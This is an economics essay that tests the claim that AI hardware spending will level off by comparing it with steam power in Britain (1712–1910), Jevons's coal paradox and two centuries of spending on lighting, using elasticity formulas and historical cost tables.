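# Steam engines, electricity and personal computers as historical tests of whether AI hardware spending will keep rising

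## What the commoditisation thesis claims and how history can test it

The commoditisation thesis is that AI hardware will become cheap, standard and widely owned, and that total spending on it will therefore level off or fall. AI hardware here means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house, power and cool them. Supporters of the thesis cite the precedents of steam engines, electric generators and computers, which all began as scarce, expensive machines with few owners and later became ordinary.

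Very large investments depend on whether the precedent holds. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) put the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (the money they spend in a year on long-lived equipment and buildings) at roughly $750 billion, almost all of it for AI. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Share prices fell sharply in November. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the fall more to that gap than to the US midterm elections, the popular explanation at the time.

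### An older version of the argument

The business writer Nicholas Carr made a similar case about ordinary computing more than twenty years ago, in a *Harvard Business Review* article that he later reprinted in parts on his blog, Rough Type. In *IT doesn’t matter, part 1*, Carr (2003) placed information technology last in a series of technologies that included the steam engine, the railway, the telegraph, the telephone, the electric generator and the internal combustion engine. Each gave an advantage to the firms that adopted it early, then became a commodity input that every firm had to buy and none could use to beat its rivals. *IT doesn’t matter, part 2* gives the example of Plumb, Burdict and Barnard, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts around 1900, which had its factory near Niagara Falls because one of the first big hydroelectric stations was there. Such a location was worth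 much less once the grid carried power everywhere.

Carr was writing about the advantage that buyers get from a technology, not how much they spend on it. His own figures show that companies devoted a growing share of their investment to computing as it became a commodity. The cost of processing power fell 120-fold, from $480 per million instructions per second in 1978 to $4 in 1995, according to Rough Type's *IT doesn’t matter, part 4*. Information technology rose from under 5% of American companies' capital expenditure in 1965 to about 15% in the early 1980s and nearly 50% at the end of the 1990s.

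Economists call the technologies on Carr's list general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (working paper 1992; *Journal of Econometrics* 1995), defined these as technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who apply the definition to electricity and information technology, state explicitly that steady improvement should keep lowering costs. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, places AI in the same class as steam, electricity and computers.

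Belonging to this class of technologies supports the commoditisation thesis less than one might expect. Almost by definition, these technologies become cheaper, but they also lead to further inventions, and every invention that runs on a technology is another reason to buy more of it.

### Four claims in one

The thesis bundles together four claims that can come true or fail separately:

1. **Price.** A unit of hardware, or of the work it does, gets cheaper.
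2. **Location.** The machines move from central sites to the people and firms that use them.
3. **Spending.** The total that everyone spends on the hardware levels off or falls.
4. **Profit.** Profits leave the companies that make the hardware.

Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, argues almost exclusively for the location claim. He likens present-day AI to the age of mainframes, the big central computers that people reached through terminals. He expects much everyday inference (running a trained model to produce answers) to move onto phones and laptops, while the training of advanced models stays in data centres. These predictions don't imply that total spending will rise or fall, because buying phones and laptops with AI chips is also spending on AI hardware.

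People who accepted the claim about price could still disagree about where the machines would be located. In 2005 Carr predicted that commoditised computing would move from companies' own premises to a few central providers, much as electricity generation had. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Finishing Off IT* agreed that computing had become a commodity, but reported that some companies were taking essential functions back from outside contractors.

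The profit claim owes most to Clayton Christensen, a Harvard scholar of business innovation. While a product is not yet good enough for its customers, profits go to firms that design the whole thing as one piece. Once it is more than good enough, standard parts take over and profits move elsewhere. Microsoft's *Modularization vs. Integration* gives this as Christensen's "Law of Conservation of Attractive Profits". In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, Christensen says the profits move to whoever controls "the performance-defining subsystem". In an AI data centre that subsystem could easily be the chip, in which case the profits would go to a hardware maker. The law also has a poor record as a forecasting tool. In 2007 Christensen used this kind of reasoning to predict, wrongly, that the iPhone would fail.

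*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) examines the AI industry layer by layer and finds that start-ups selling applications have so far faced commoditisation, while chip makers have earned well from a bottleneck. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres.

Spending can fall for reasons unrelated to cheap, widely owned machines, which complicates the spending claim. MacCarthy expects it to fall because investors are building more data centres than customers will pay for, as they once did with railways and internet cables. In his account low prices result from the glut, whereas in the commoditisation thesis they cause the fall in spending. A bust in AI construction would therefore match the thesis's prediction without being much evidence for its reasoning.

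### When a lower price means more spending

Spending is price times quantity, so a falling price settles nothing until one knows how much more people buy. The usual measure is the price elasticity of demand, written ε: the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, demand takes the form

Q = A·P^(−ε)

where Q is the quantity, P the price, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as incomes and the number of known uses. Multiplying by P gives spending:

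P·Q = A·P^(1−ε)

If the price halves and ε is 1.5, buyers take 2.83 times as much and spending rises by about 41%. If ε is 0.5, they take 1.41 times as much and spending falls by about 29%. If ε is exactly 1, the quantity doubles and spending stays the same. Use grows in all three cases, which energy economists call the rebound effect, so a boom in use does not refute the thesis. The thesis requires ε to be below 1, or to drop below 1 at some point. The second possibility is more plausible, since most products reach saturation, after which further price cuts add little use.

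A claim about prices can easily turn into a claim about spending without the writer noticing, as happens in Battelle Media's *AI Can’t Cost This Much (Predictions 2026, #8)* (2026). Battelle doubts that OpenAI will ever spend the more than $1.4 trillion it has committed to its partners, because he expects the cost of delivering AI to fall. He asks the reader to imagine analysts in 1960 who know today's demand for computing and price it at the cost of a 1960 IBM machine. Their total would be many times larger than the world economy.

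Battelle's example shows why it is a mistake to multiply an old price by a new quantity. But even at the right price, total spending is still far higher than anything people spent on computers in 1960. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes American spending on computers as negligible in 1959 and about 1% of GDP in 2000. The example therefore supports Battelle's claim about prices well, but counts against his claim about spending.

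In the 2025 dispute over whether more efficient AI models need less hardware, Epoch AI framed the question in terms of a related measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ). This is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent and output stays the same. When one input gets cheaper, its share of total spending grows if σ is above one, because buyers use so much more of it, and shrinks if σ is below one.

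The two elasticities are close relatives. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derives the link for labour, and the same algebra works for compute, the processing capacity that trains or runs AI models. Without Hamermesh's minus signs it reads

ε = (1 − s)·σ + s·η

where s is the input's share of total costs and η is the price elasticity of demand for the final product. The first term is substitution. The second is scale: a cheaper input makes the product cheaper, so the firm sells more of it and needs more of every input. When s is tiny, a cheaper input hardly changes the product's price, the scale term almost vanishes, and ε is nearly the same as σ.

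Epoch AI puts spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of GDP. With s = 0.006 and illustrative values of σ = 1.5 and η = 1, ε is 1.497. The shortcut of using σ for ε is less accurate for a company that spends heavily on compute. If compute made up 60% of its costs, the same σ and η would give an ε of 1.2, half of it from demand for the company's own product.

### Machines in place and machines bought this year

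Even a correct forecast of demand can mislead about spending, because people use the whole stock of machines already installed, while manufacturers live on what customers buy in a given year. Yearly purchases have to cover two things, replacing what has worn out and adding to the stock. Take a stock of 100 machines that wears out by 20% a year and grows by 50%, then 30%, then 10%:

| Year | Stock at start | Worn out | Added | Purchases | Stock at end |
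|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 195 |
| 3 | 195 | 39 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 214.5 |

In the third year of this example, 10% more machines are in use than the year before, but manufacturers sell 22% fewer. Sales fall because growth in the number of machines has slowed, even though nobody has stopped using them. Any growth below about 18.5% that year would reduce purchases. If the price of a machine is also falling, revenue drops faster than unit sales.

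The economist J. M. Clark described this mechanism in 1917. According to an abstract of his article digitised by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shifts in demand for a finished product cause larger and more sudden shifts in demand for the equipment that makes it. Clark thought this explained a significant part of economic crises.

Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, found that in late 2026 Wall Street analysts trimmed their forecasts for AI construction in the same weeks that companies renting out AI chips reported customers lined up for years. The distinction between purchases and use explains how both could happen, since the analysts were forecasting purchases while the customers were waiting to use chips already in place.

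### What old price and spending figures cannot show

We can test the thesis by comparing how far prices fell in earlier cases with what happened to spending afterwards, but changes in A, from the demand formula, complicate the comparison. Over the decades in which steam power or computing got cheaper, people also got richer and found new uses for the machines, and both changes raised demand at any given price.

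If the price of a machine halves over twenty years while the quantity sold quadruples, spending doubles. Attributing all of the increase in quantity to the lower price gives an elasticity of 2. But if higher incomes and new uses would have doubled demand anyway, the true elasticity is 1, and the price cut on its own added nothing to spending. The price and quantity data are the same in both cases. The effects also cannot be cleanly separated, since many of the new uses appeared only because the machines had become cheap.

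Demand can also affect prices. MacCarthy reports soaring prices for scarce chips in 2026, especially memory chips, because demand has outrun supply. Chip prices from that year would therefore reveal little about how buyers respond to cheaper hardware.

The test also depends on how similar the cases are. Wang and Chen call the comparison with earlier booms "useful but dangerous" because AI's supply chain and way of making money are different. Economists also disagree about how similar the older cases are to each other. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology was not as great an invention as electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the eras of the two technologies and concluded that they were similar.

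Historical figures can still do a more modest job. They can show whether spending did fall once a technology became cheap, how long that took, and which of the four claims came true together. For any one technology that comes down to five questions:

1. **Price:** how far did the cost of a unit of work fall (an hour of one horsepower, a kilowatt-hour, a calculation), as well as the price of the machine itself?
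2. **Use:** how much more of that work did people have done?
3. **Spending:** did yearly spending rise or fall, both in inflation-adjusted money and as a share of GDP?
4. **Location:** where did the machines stand, and who owned them?
5. **Profit:** who kept the gains, out of the makers, the operators and the customers?

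## Steam engines, 1712 to 1910: cheaper power and higher spending

Steam has the longest record of the technologies that supporters of the thesis cite. In Britain, a horsepower of steam cost 88% less per year in 1910 than in 1760. Over those 150 years, engines went from being rare machines at mines to ordinary equipment in mills, breweries and waterworks, and yearly spending on steam power rose about 230-fold. The spending estimates are rough, but errors in them could not account for such a large rise.

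### How each engine saved coal

Thomas Newcomen built his 1712 engine to pump water out of mines. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) describes how it worked. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, so the other end rose and lifted the pump rods. The engine was simple and reliable, but it wasted coal because the cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke and the next charge of steam had to reheat it.

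James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, reduced that waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston. In a version he patented in 1782, steam pushed on each side of the piston in turn, which made the motion even enough to drive machinery.

Watt's engines ran at little more than atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure saves coal if the engine also lets the steam expand. A valve cuts off the supply early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder keeps pushing the piston as it expands. The higher the starting pressure, the more work each pound of steam can do. Richard Trevithick's first high-pressure engines, around 1800, did not use expansion. They released their used steam into the air, which made them compact and cheap to install, but they burned about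 25% more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. About a decade later, Trevithick achieved the coal saving by combining high pressure, expansion and a condenser in a pumping engine for the Cornish mines.

Compound engines expand steam in two stages, first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger one at lower pressure. In a single cylinder, steam that expands a long way also cools a long way and chills the metal, a milder form of Newcomen's problem. Splitting the expansion reduces the temperature swing in each cylinder. Ships later used three stages. *A Review of Marine Engineering* gives an average of 1.52 lb of coal per horsepower-hour for 28 three-stage engines at sea, compared with 1.83 lb in 1881.

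*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the coal use of engines on land at about 30 lb per horsepower per hour before Watt, 12.5 lb with Watt's engine, 5 lb with high pressure in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb in the early twentieth. Crafts's 2003 working paper of the same title gives the unit as "per hp per year", which must be a slip, since 30 lb of coal is far too little to produce one horsepower for a year.

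Measurements from the time confirm the hourly unit. Engineers rated engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could lift by one foot on one bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton found an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle, as reported in William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)* (1844). One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour, so a bushel supplied 2.8 horsepower-hours. At 84 lb to the bushel, the engines burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour.

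### Charging for the coal saved

A syndicate known as the Proprietors held the rights to Newcomen's steam engine until 1733 and asked users for royalties of up to £350 a year. Nuvolari and colleagues count 95 engines built in that period, about four a year, and 442 over the next four decades, about eleven a year. Cheaper access probably explains part of the increase, but ironworks also took up the engine during those decades, so demand would have grown anyway.

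Boulton and Watt, the partnership that sold Watt's engine, charged customers according to how much coal it saved. The customer paid for the parts and the building work. The partners supplied drawings, supervision and a few critical components at cost, then collected a third of the value of the coal saved each year compared with a Newcomen engine. To set the baseline, a committee watched two Newcomen engines at the Poldice mine in Cornwall for two months in 1778. Its report, reprinted by Pole, recorded that the engines burned 14,080 bushels of coal in 61 days. Their duty was about 7 million foot-pounds per bushel.

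By Pole's figures, seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall had an average duty of 19.6 million in 1793. An engine with that duty would have done the work at Poldice with about 5,060 bushels of coal, saving 9,020. The mine would have owed Boulton and Watt a royalty equal to the price of roughly 3,000 bushels, but its combined bill for coal and royalty would still have fallen by 43%.

The mine owners later complained that the standard was too easy to beat. It left out Smeaton's improvements to the Newcomen engine, which had raised its duty by 40 or 50%. If the standard had been an improved engine, the royalty at Poldice would have been about half as much. Watt admitted the omission in a letter to Smeaton, which Pole quotes: "our own interest makes us except your improved engines".

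A royalty on saved coal is worth most where coal is expensive. Cornwall had to ship its coal from Wales, and Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, reports that Cornish engines made up more than 40% of Boulton and Watt's business between 1777 and 1782. On the coalfields, where fuel cost almost nothing, many buyers did not need an efficient engine. The historians John Kanefsky and John Robey listed 2,191 engines built in Britain during the eighteenth century, and an updated list has 2,279. Between 1775 and 1800, when customers could choose either design, the updated list has 616 Newcomen engines and 479 of Watt's more efficient ones.

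### Cornwall without the patent

By the 1790s several Cornish mines were running engines that infringed Boulton and Watt's patent. The firm won its court case in 1799. The patent expired in 1800, and Cornish orders to the firm stopped.

After the royalty ended, mine owners neglected their engines, and performance at first declined. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design and duty of each engine so that everyone could copy the best. Trevithick took out no patent on his Cornish engine. Nuvolari attributes this openness to how the district did business. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines in general improved, while engineers worked from job to job and needed their results to be known. Cornish engineers received only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750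 and 1852.

The average duty in Cornwall rose from 28 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal in the early 1820s to more than 50 million in the 1840s, and the best engines passed 100 million. With the 94 lb bushel that Pole used for Cornish reports, 100 million equals 1.9 lb of coal per horsepower-hour. The best Cornish engines of the 1840s therefore used about as little coal for the same work as factory engines sixty years later.

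Historians disagree about how much Watt's patent had delayed this progress. Nuvolari thinks it did a great deal of harm, noting that Boulton and Watt obstructed Jonathan Hornblower's attempts to improve the compound engine he had developed in 1781. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, attribute the delay in high-pressure steam to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. Prices outside Cornwall fit the sceptics' view better, because power in the textile districts did not become cheaper soon after 1800, as it should have if the patent had been the main obstacle.

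### Cost times horsepower

Crafts assembled estimates of the annual cost of one steam horsepower and the number of steam horsepower in Britain. The cost covers interest, depreciation, coal and labour. The last column of the table is this cost multiplied by the number of horsepower.

| Year | Capital cost per hp | Annual cost per hp | Steam horsepower | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | £42 | £33.5 | 5,000 | £0.17m |
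| 1800 | £56 | £20.4 | 35,000 | £0.7m |
| 1830 | £60 | £20.4 | 165,000 | £3.4m |
| 1850 | £37 | £13.4 | 487,500 | £6.5m |
| 1870 | £25 | £8.0 | 2,060,000 | £16m |
| 1907–10 | £15 | £4.0 | 9,659,000 | £39m |

The 1760 cost is for a mine pump. The other costs are for a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap, so applying them to every engine in the country understates spending in places like Cornwall. The last row combines horsepower from 1907 with a cost from 1910. Around the middle of the 19th century, engineers also switched from "nominal" horsepower, based on the size of the cylinder, to "indicated" horsepower, which was closer to real output. The switch exaggerates the growth between 1830 and 1850.

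Between 1760 and 1830, the price of a steam engine rose 43% per horsepower, while the cost of a year's power fell 39%. The two did not fall together until after 1830.

Total coal use also grew. Coal per horsepower-hour fell by a factor of 15, but horsepower rose by a factor of more than 1,900. If engines ran for similar hours, their coal consumption rose about 130-fold. The economist William Stanley Jevons had pointed out this pattern by 1865.

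The spending in the table includes fuel and wages, whereas the commoditisation thesis is about purchases of hardware. We can roughly estimate those purchases from the additions to horsepower. Britain added about 4,300 horsepower a year between 1800 and 1830, worth £0.25 million a year at £56 to £60 per horsepower. From 1830 to 1870 it added 47,000 a year, worth between £1.2 million and £2.8 million depending on which year's price is used. From 1870 to 1907 it added 205,000 a year, worth £3 million to £5 million. So annual spending on additional engines kept rising, even though the price per horsepower had fallen to a quarter of its 1830 level by the end of the period.

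Spending on additions to the stock of engines was well under 1% of GDP throughout, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether that share grew. They also leave out replacements, which must have mattered increasingly as the stock aged. These gaps are the best starting point for defending the thesis in the case of steam.

Total spending on steam power did rise as a share of GDP. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites a British GDP of £523 million for 1850, so spending of £6.5 million was about 1.2% of GDP. The later papers imply a GDP of around £2.05 billion in 1910, so spending of £39 million was about 1.9%. General prices were almost the same in 1910 as in 1870, so inflation does not explain the rise in spending over those forty years.

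Crafts also estimates steam's income share, the part of national income that engines earned as capital. It rose from 0.1% in 1760–1800 to 0.5% in 1830–50 and 2.2% in 1870–1910. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.9% above, because the engines' earnings alone should not exceed total spending on steam power, which also includes coal and wages. Crafts calculated the 2.2% differently, from the engines' share of the total capital stock. Neither figure is probably accurate to the decimal place, but both measures rose.

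### Why this is not an elasticity

Putting the first and last rows of the table into the demand formula gives an elasticity of about 3.6, which would mean that buyers responded very strongly to lower prices. The middle rows show that this estimate is very unreliable. Horsepower rose 4.7-fold between 1800 and 1830, when the price did not change, and 4.7-fold again between 1870 and 1907, when the price halved. Much of the growth therefore had causes other than the price at the time. Some buyers after 1800 may have been responding late to Watt's earlier savings, and a growing economy needed more power at any given price.

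Allowing for economic growth partly corrects the estimate. From 1850 to 1910, horsepower rose about 20-fold and GDP about fourfold. If demand for power would have kept pace with GDP at an unchanged price, the fall in price accounts for the remaining fivefold increase. Since the price fell to 30% of its 1850 level, the elasticity is roughly 1.3. It has to be above 1 when spending on power rises as a share of GDP, but this estimate attributes every new use of power that appeared in those sixty years to the fall in price.

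Differences in the price of coal provide clearer evidence. When the government began refunding the duty on coal used to drain Cornish mines, Pole wrote, owners brought in Newcomen engines "in great numbers" and returned to mines they had abandoned for lack of drainage. Nuvolari and colleagues compared British counties between 1775 and 1800 and estimated that each extra shilling on the price of coal meant 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines in a county. For Watt engines, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, which makes sense because they burned much less coal. Neither result can be converted into an elasticity for the whole country, but both show that lower running costs brought in buyers.

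Steamships show how a cheaper input can create a use that barely existed before. Early steamships burned 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour and needed so much of the hold for fuel that long cargo voyages were uneconomic. Consumption had fallen to about 2.5 lb by 1870, when, according to Crafts, steamships could carry cargo economically for up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East.

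### Thirty years at the same price

The cost of steam power stayed at £20.4 between 1800 and 1830, which is odd because the patent had expired, manufacturers were competing and a much better design was on public display in Cornwall. Other prices were falling at the time, so the cost if anything rose in real terms. Crafts found little technical advance outside the mines from 1800 to about 1840, and no fall in the cost of engines.

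Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) note in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* that Lancashire's mill owners kept preferring Watt's low-pressure engine, although they knew about the Cornish engine and people discussed its fuel economy widely and immediately. Coal was cheap near Manchester, so saving it was worth less, and the Cornish engine cost more to set up. Spinning mills also needed a more dependable supply of power than pumps did. High-pressure engines became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of the improved Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

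*Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the annual cost per horsepower at about £24 to £25 for engines by Boulton and Watt and a competitor, Fenton, Murray & Wood, and at a little under £15 for compound engines by the 1840s. These separate estimates are higher than Crafts's but show a fall of similar size.

Meanwhile steam had a strong competitor in the water wheel. Steam did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. Steam then overtook water, although water power kept growing, to 230,000 horsepower in 1870. *Comparative Costs* concludes that water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Compound engines made the cost difference trivial, and by then expanding industries needed more power than the available rivers could supply.

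Steam's effect on productivity also came late. According to Crafts, stationary engines added 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830, 0.12 points between 1850 and 1870, and 0.14 points between 1870 and 1910. Crafts estimates that steam's main effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and attributes the lag to the time it took to understand what steam could do. In 1830 steam engines were only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock, and Britain had less than 2% of the steam horsepower it would have in 1907. Yet an observer that year could reasonably have concluded that the technology was mature, because Watt's engine was six decades old and prices had been flat for three decades.

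### The Suffolk survey

Crafts's account depends on counts of steam engines, which for the nineteenth century rely heavily on the Factory Returns, government reports meant mainly to record the employment of women and children. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, tested these counts by searching newspapers, tax records, trade directories and manufacturers' registers for every fixed engine in Suffolk, a farming county in eastern England.

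The 1850 return covered only textile mills and listed three engines in Suffolk, with a combined 17 horsepower. Bottomley found 66 engines there, with 697 horsepower. The 1870 return was supposed to cover most manufacturing and recorded 1,792 horsepower. Bottomley's total was 5,186, nearly three times as much, with large amounts in flour milling, machine making and fertiliser. That total still excludes portable engines, which farmers could hire from contractors.

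Scaled up to the whole United Kingdom, the survey implies about 3.3 million horsepower of capacity in 1870, 60% above the standard estimate. This calculation is based on the assumption that inspectors overlooked manufacturing engines at the same rate everywhere. Bottomley considers this assumption cautious because Suffolk's inspector was unusually diligent. But a big Lancashire cotton mill must have been harder to miss than a country brewery, so the true number could be lower.

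At £8 per horsepower, the revised total of 3.3 million horsepower would have cost £26 million in 1870, instead of £16 million. Spending would then have risen by a little under half by 1910 while the price halved, compared with more than doubling in the original figures. The revised rise would be larger if the 1907 count also missed engines.

Bottomley also objects to how economists measure steam's importance. They usually estimate the extra cost of doing the same work with water or wind, which was very small for early steam, but often neither could have done the work at any price. In 1858 the market town of Bury St Edmunds asked for advice on its water supply and learned that the river had too little fall to raise the water. A steam engine of about 8 horsepower did the job the following year. London's sewage pumps needed 2,528 horsepower, while an above-average water wheel supplied about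 40.

This argument works well for the later nineteenth century but is weaker for the decades before 1830. Suffolk had only 16 known engines in 1837. Its steam power then doubled every six or seven years, before most factories had adopted high-pressure steam and while better coastal shipping was making coal cheaper. The Suffolk evidence still supports the view that steam was marginal during the early industrial revolution, but steam use seems to have taken off sooner and spread to more trades than Crafts allowed.

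### Who owned the engines and who gained

Commoditisation made steam engines widely owned. In 1760 they were mostly mine pumps. By 1870 Suffolk had them in printing works, carpenters' shops and breweries, although mining and cotton still had almost half of Britain's steam power, according to Crafts. But there had been no earlier stage in which steam power was supplied centrally. A shaft or belt could carry power only a short distance, so from the beginning engines stood where the work was done, and their users normally owned them.

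In another sense, steam concentrated power. Water wheels had to be spread out along a river because each one used up some of its fall, whereas engines could stand side by side. In the port of Ipswich, Bottomley found a fertiliser works with 193 horsepower next to a farm machinery maker with 500. The town's seventeen windmills had together produced about 116 horsepower in 1841.

The gains went mainly to the people who used the power. Boulton and Watt could claim a third of the coal savings only until their patent expired in 1800, after which they were one manufacturer among several. The engineers who improved the Cornish engine did worse. John Taylor, a leading mine owner quoted by Nuvolari, wrote in 1830 that since Boulton and Watt's time "no one who has improved our engines has reaped pecuniary reward". On Crafts's figures, users in 1910 paid about £38 million less for power than it would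 have cost at the 1870 price, a saving of 1.8% of GDP. Competition would have forced many of them to pass some of that saving on to their own customers, much as Carr later argued for computing. Crafts's estimates don't include the engine makers' margins, but their market was adding nearly fifty times as much horsepower a year as it had in the three decades after Watt's patent expired.

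## Jevons's coal argument and two centuries of demand for energy

By 1865 steam engines did far more work per ton of coal than they had a century earlier, yet Britain was burning more coal and some people feared a shortage. A common reassurance was that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply. A good engine got only about a sixth of the work that its coal could in theory provide, so there seemed to be plenty of room for improvement. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons called this reasoning "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that Britain would burn more coal as it learned to use it more efficiently.

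### Why saving coal could mean burning more

Jevons set household coal aside. It made up about a third of the total, and families that put up with smaller fires would leave more coal for later generations. Industry was different, because a firm that saves coal also lowers its costs. If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, their profits rise and attract new capital. More iron reaches the market, its price falls, and buyers take more of it. Eventually the number of furnaces grows so much that they burn more coal in total, although each one burns less.

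The best example in the book is Scottish iron. Ironworks there cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal use then grew tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Jevons saw the same pattern in the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early steam pump wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use, and Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engines burned a great deal of coal because they were economical enough to be worth running.

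Jevons's argument is weakest where it moves from cheaper iron to higher total coal use, because this follows only if buyers respond strongly enough to the lower price. Jevons conceded that this might not happen within a single trade, but added that progress in one trade stimulates most of the others. This addition makes the argument much harder to test, since figures from one industry could not refute it.

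Jevons expected a better engine to open up three uses that were barely affordable in 1865: pumping sewage out of towns, ploughing, and shipping. His forecast was good for sewage and shipping. If anything, he was too cautious about the engines. He quoted 2.5 lb of coal per horsepower-hour as the best a steam engine would probably manage, but ships later averaged about 1.5 lb.

Jevons's forecast about coal itself turned out worse. He feared that Britain would lose the cheap coal on which its industrial lead depended, though his preface says that fuel may become dear but will never be "positively wanting". Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* says his main mistake was treating coal as if it were the only source of industrial energy, which left out petroleum and hydroelectric power. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the argument "over-strained and exaggerated"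 in 1936, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Jevons had considered substitutes and mocked the popular science writer Dr Lardner for predicting that electricity and other agents would replace coal. He replied, correctly, that electricity could distribute power but not create it, but this did not rule out other fuels.

This mistake does not refute the efficiency argument, but it matters to anyone who sells equipment or fuel. Demand for the work can keep growing while customers abandon a particular way of doing it.

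### When an efficiency gain raises total use

The demand formula from the opening section gives the exact condition. Let p be the price of coal and e the amount of work that a ton of coal does. If coal is the only cost, a unit of work costs p/e, and people buy Q = A·(p/e)^(−ε) units. The coal burned is Q divided by e:

C = A·p^(−ε)·e^(ε−1)

At a given coal price, better engines raise coal use only if ε, the price elasticity of demand for the work, is above 1. If engine efficiency doubles, coal use rises 41% when ε is 1.5 and falls 29% when ε is 0.5, the same percentages by which spending changes when a price halves. An engineer who assumed the amount of work stayed the same would expect coal use to fall 50%.

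Energy economists express the rebound effect as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. With a 20% rebound, 80% of the saving remains. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total consumption rises, which they call backfire or the Jevons paradox. For small improvements, the direct rebound equals the elasticity ε, so an elasticity of 0.2 means a 20% rebound.

Backfire requires a higher elasticity when fuel is only part of the cost of a service. If coal accounts for a share k of the price, a 1% saving in coal lowers the price by only k%, so ε has to exceed 1/k for total coal use to rise. Coal made up about a tenth of the price of rail travel in nineteenth-century Britain. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% improvement in locomotives' fuel efficiency would have made tickets about 1% cheaper and cut the railways' coal use by about 8%. Railways burned much more coal as the century went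 on, mainly because the network grew, tickets became cheaper for other reasons and passengers became richer.

### What Britain spent on light

In *Long run demand for energy services* (2014), the energy economist Roger Fouquet estimated elasticities of demand for home heating, passenger transport and lighting in the United Kingdom over two hundred years. He measured the service itself, such as light or distance travelled, so that a candle could be compared with an electric bulb.

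The method is easiest to follow for lighting, which Fouquet and Pearson had studied first, in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). They took candle prices from the accounts of institutions such as Eton College and the Navy, and later prices from gas companies and government statistics. They used estimates of lamp efficiency to convert each fuel into lumen-hours, which measure the light given off over time. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700.

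The first four columns below are their figures, with money in pounds of the year 2000. Multiplying price by use gives the last two.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per head | Lumen-hours per head | Spending on light per head | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | £2,000 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
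| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person's light for a whole year was equal to one wax candle burning for about 85 hours. By 2000 it was equal to a 100-watt bulb burning day and night. (Fouquet and Pearson's text has four hours a day, which comes from a slip in converting lumen-hours.)

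Spending on lighting per head rose about sevenfold during the nineteenth century. It fell slightly between 1900 and 1950, then by about 40% over the next fifty years. Total spending fell from about £2.6 billion in 1900 to £1.9 billion in 2000, even though the population grew by nearly half. In lighting, then, the commoditisation thesis's claim about spending eventually came true, but only after a century in which it would have been badly wrong. These figures cover fuel but not lamps, because Fouquet and Pearson could not find enough data on lamp prices.

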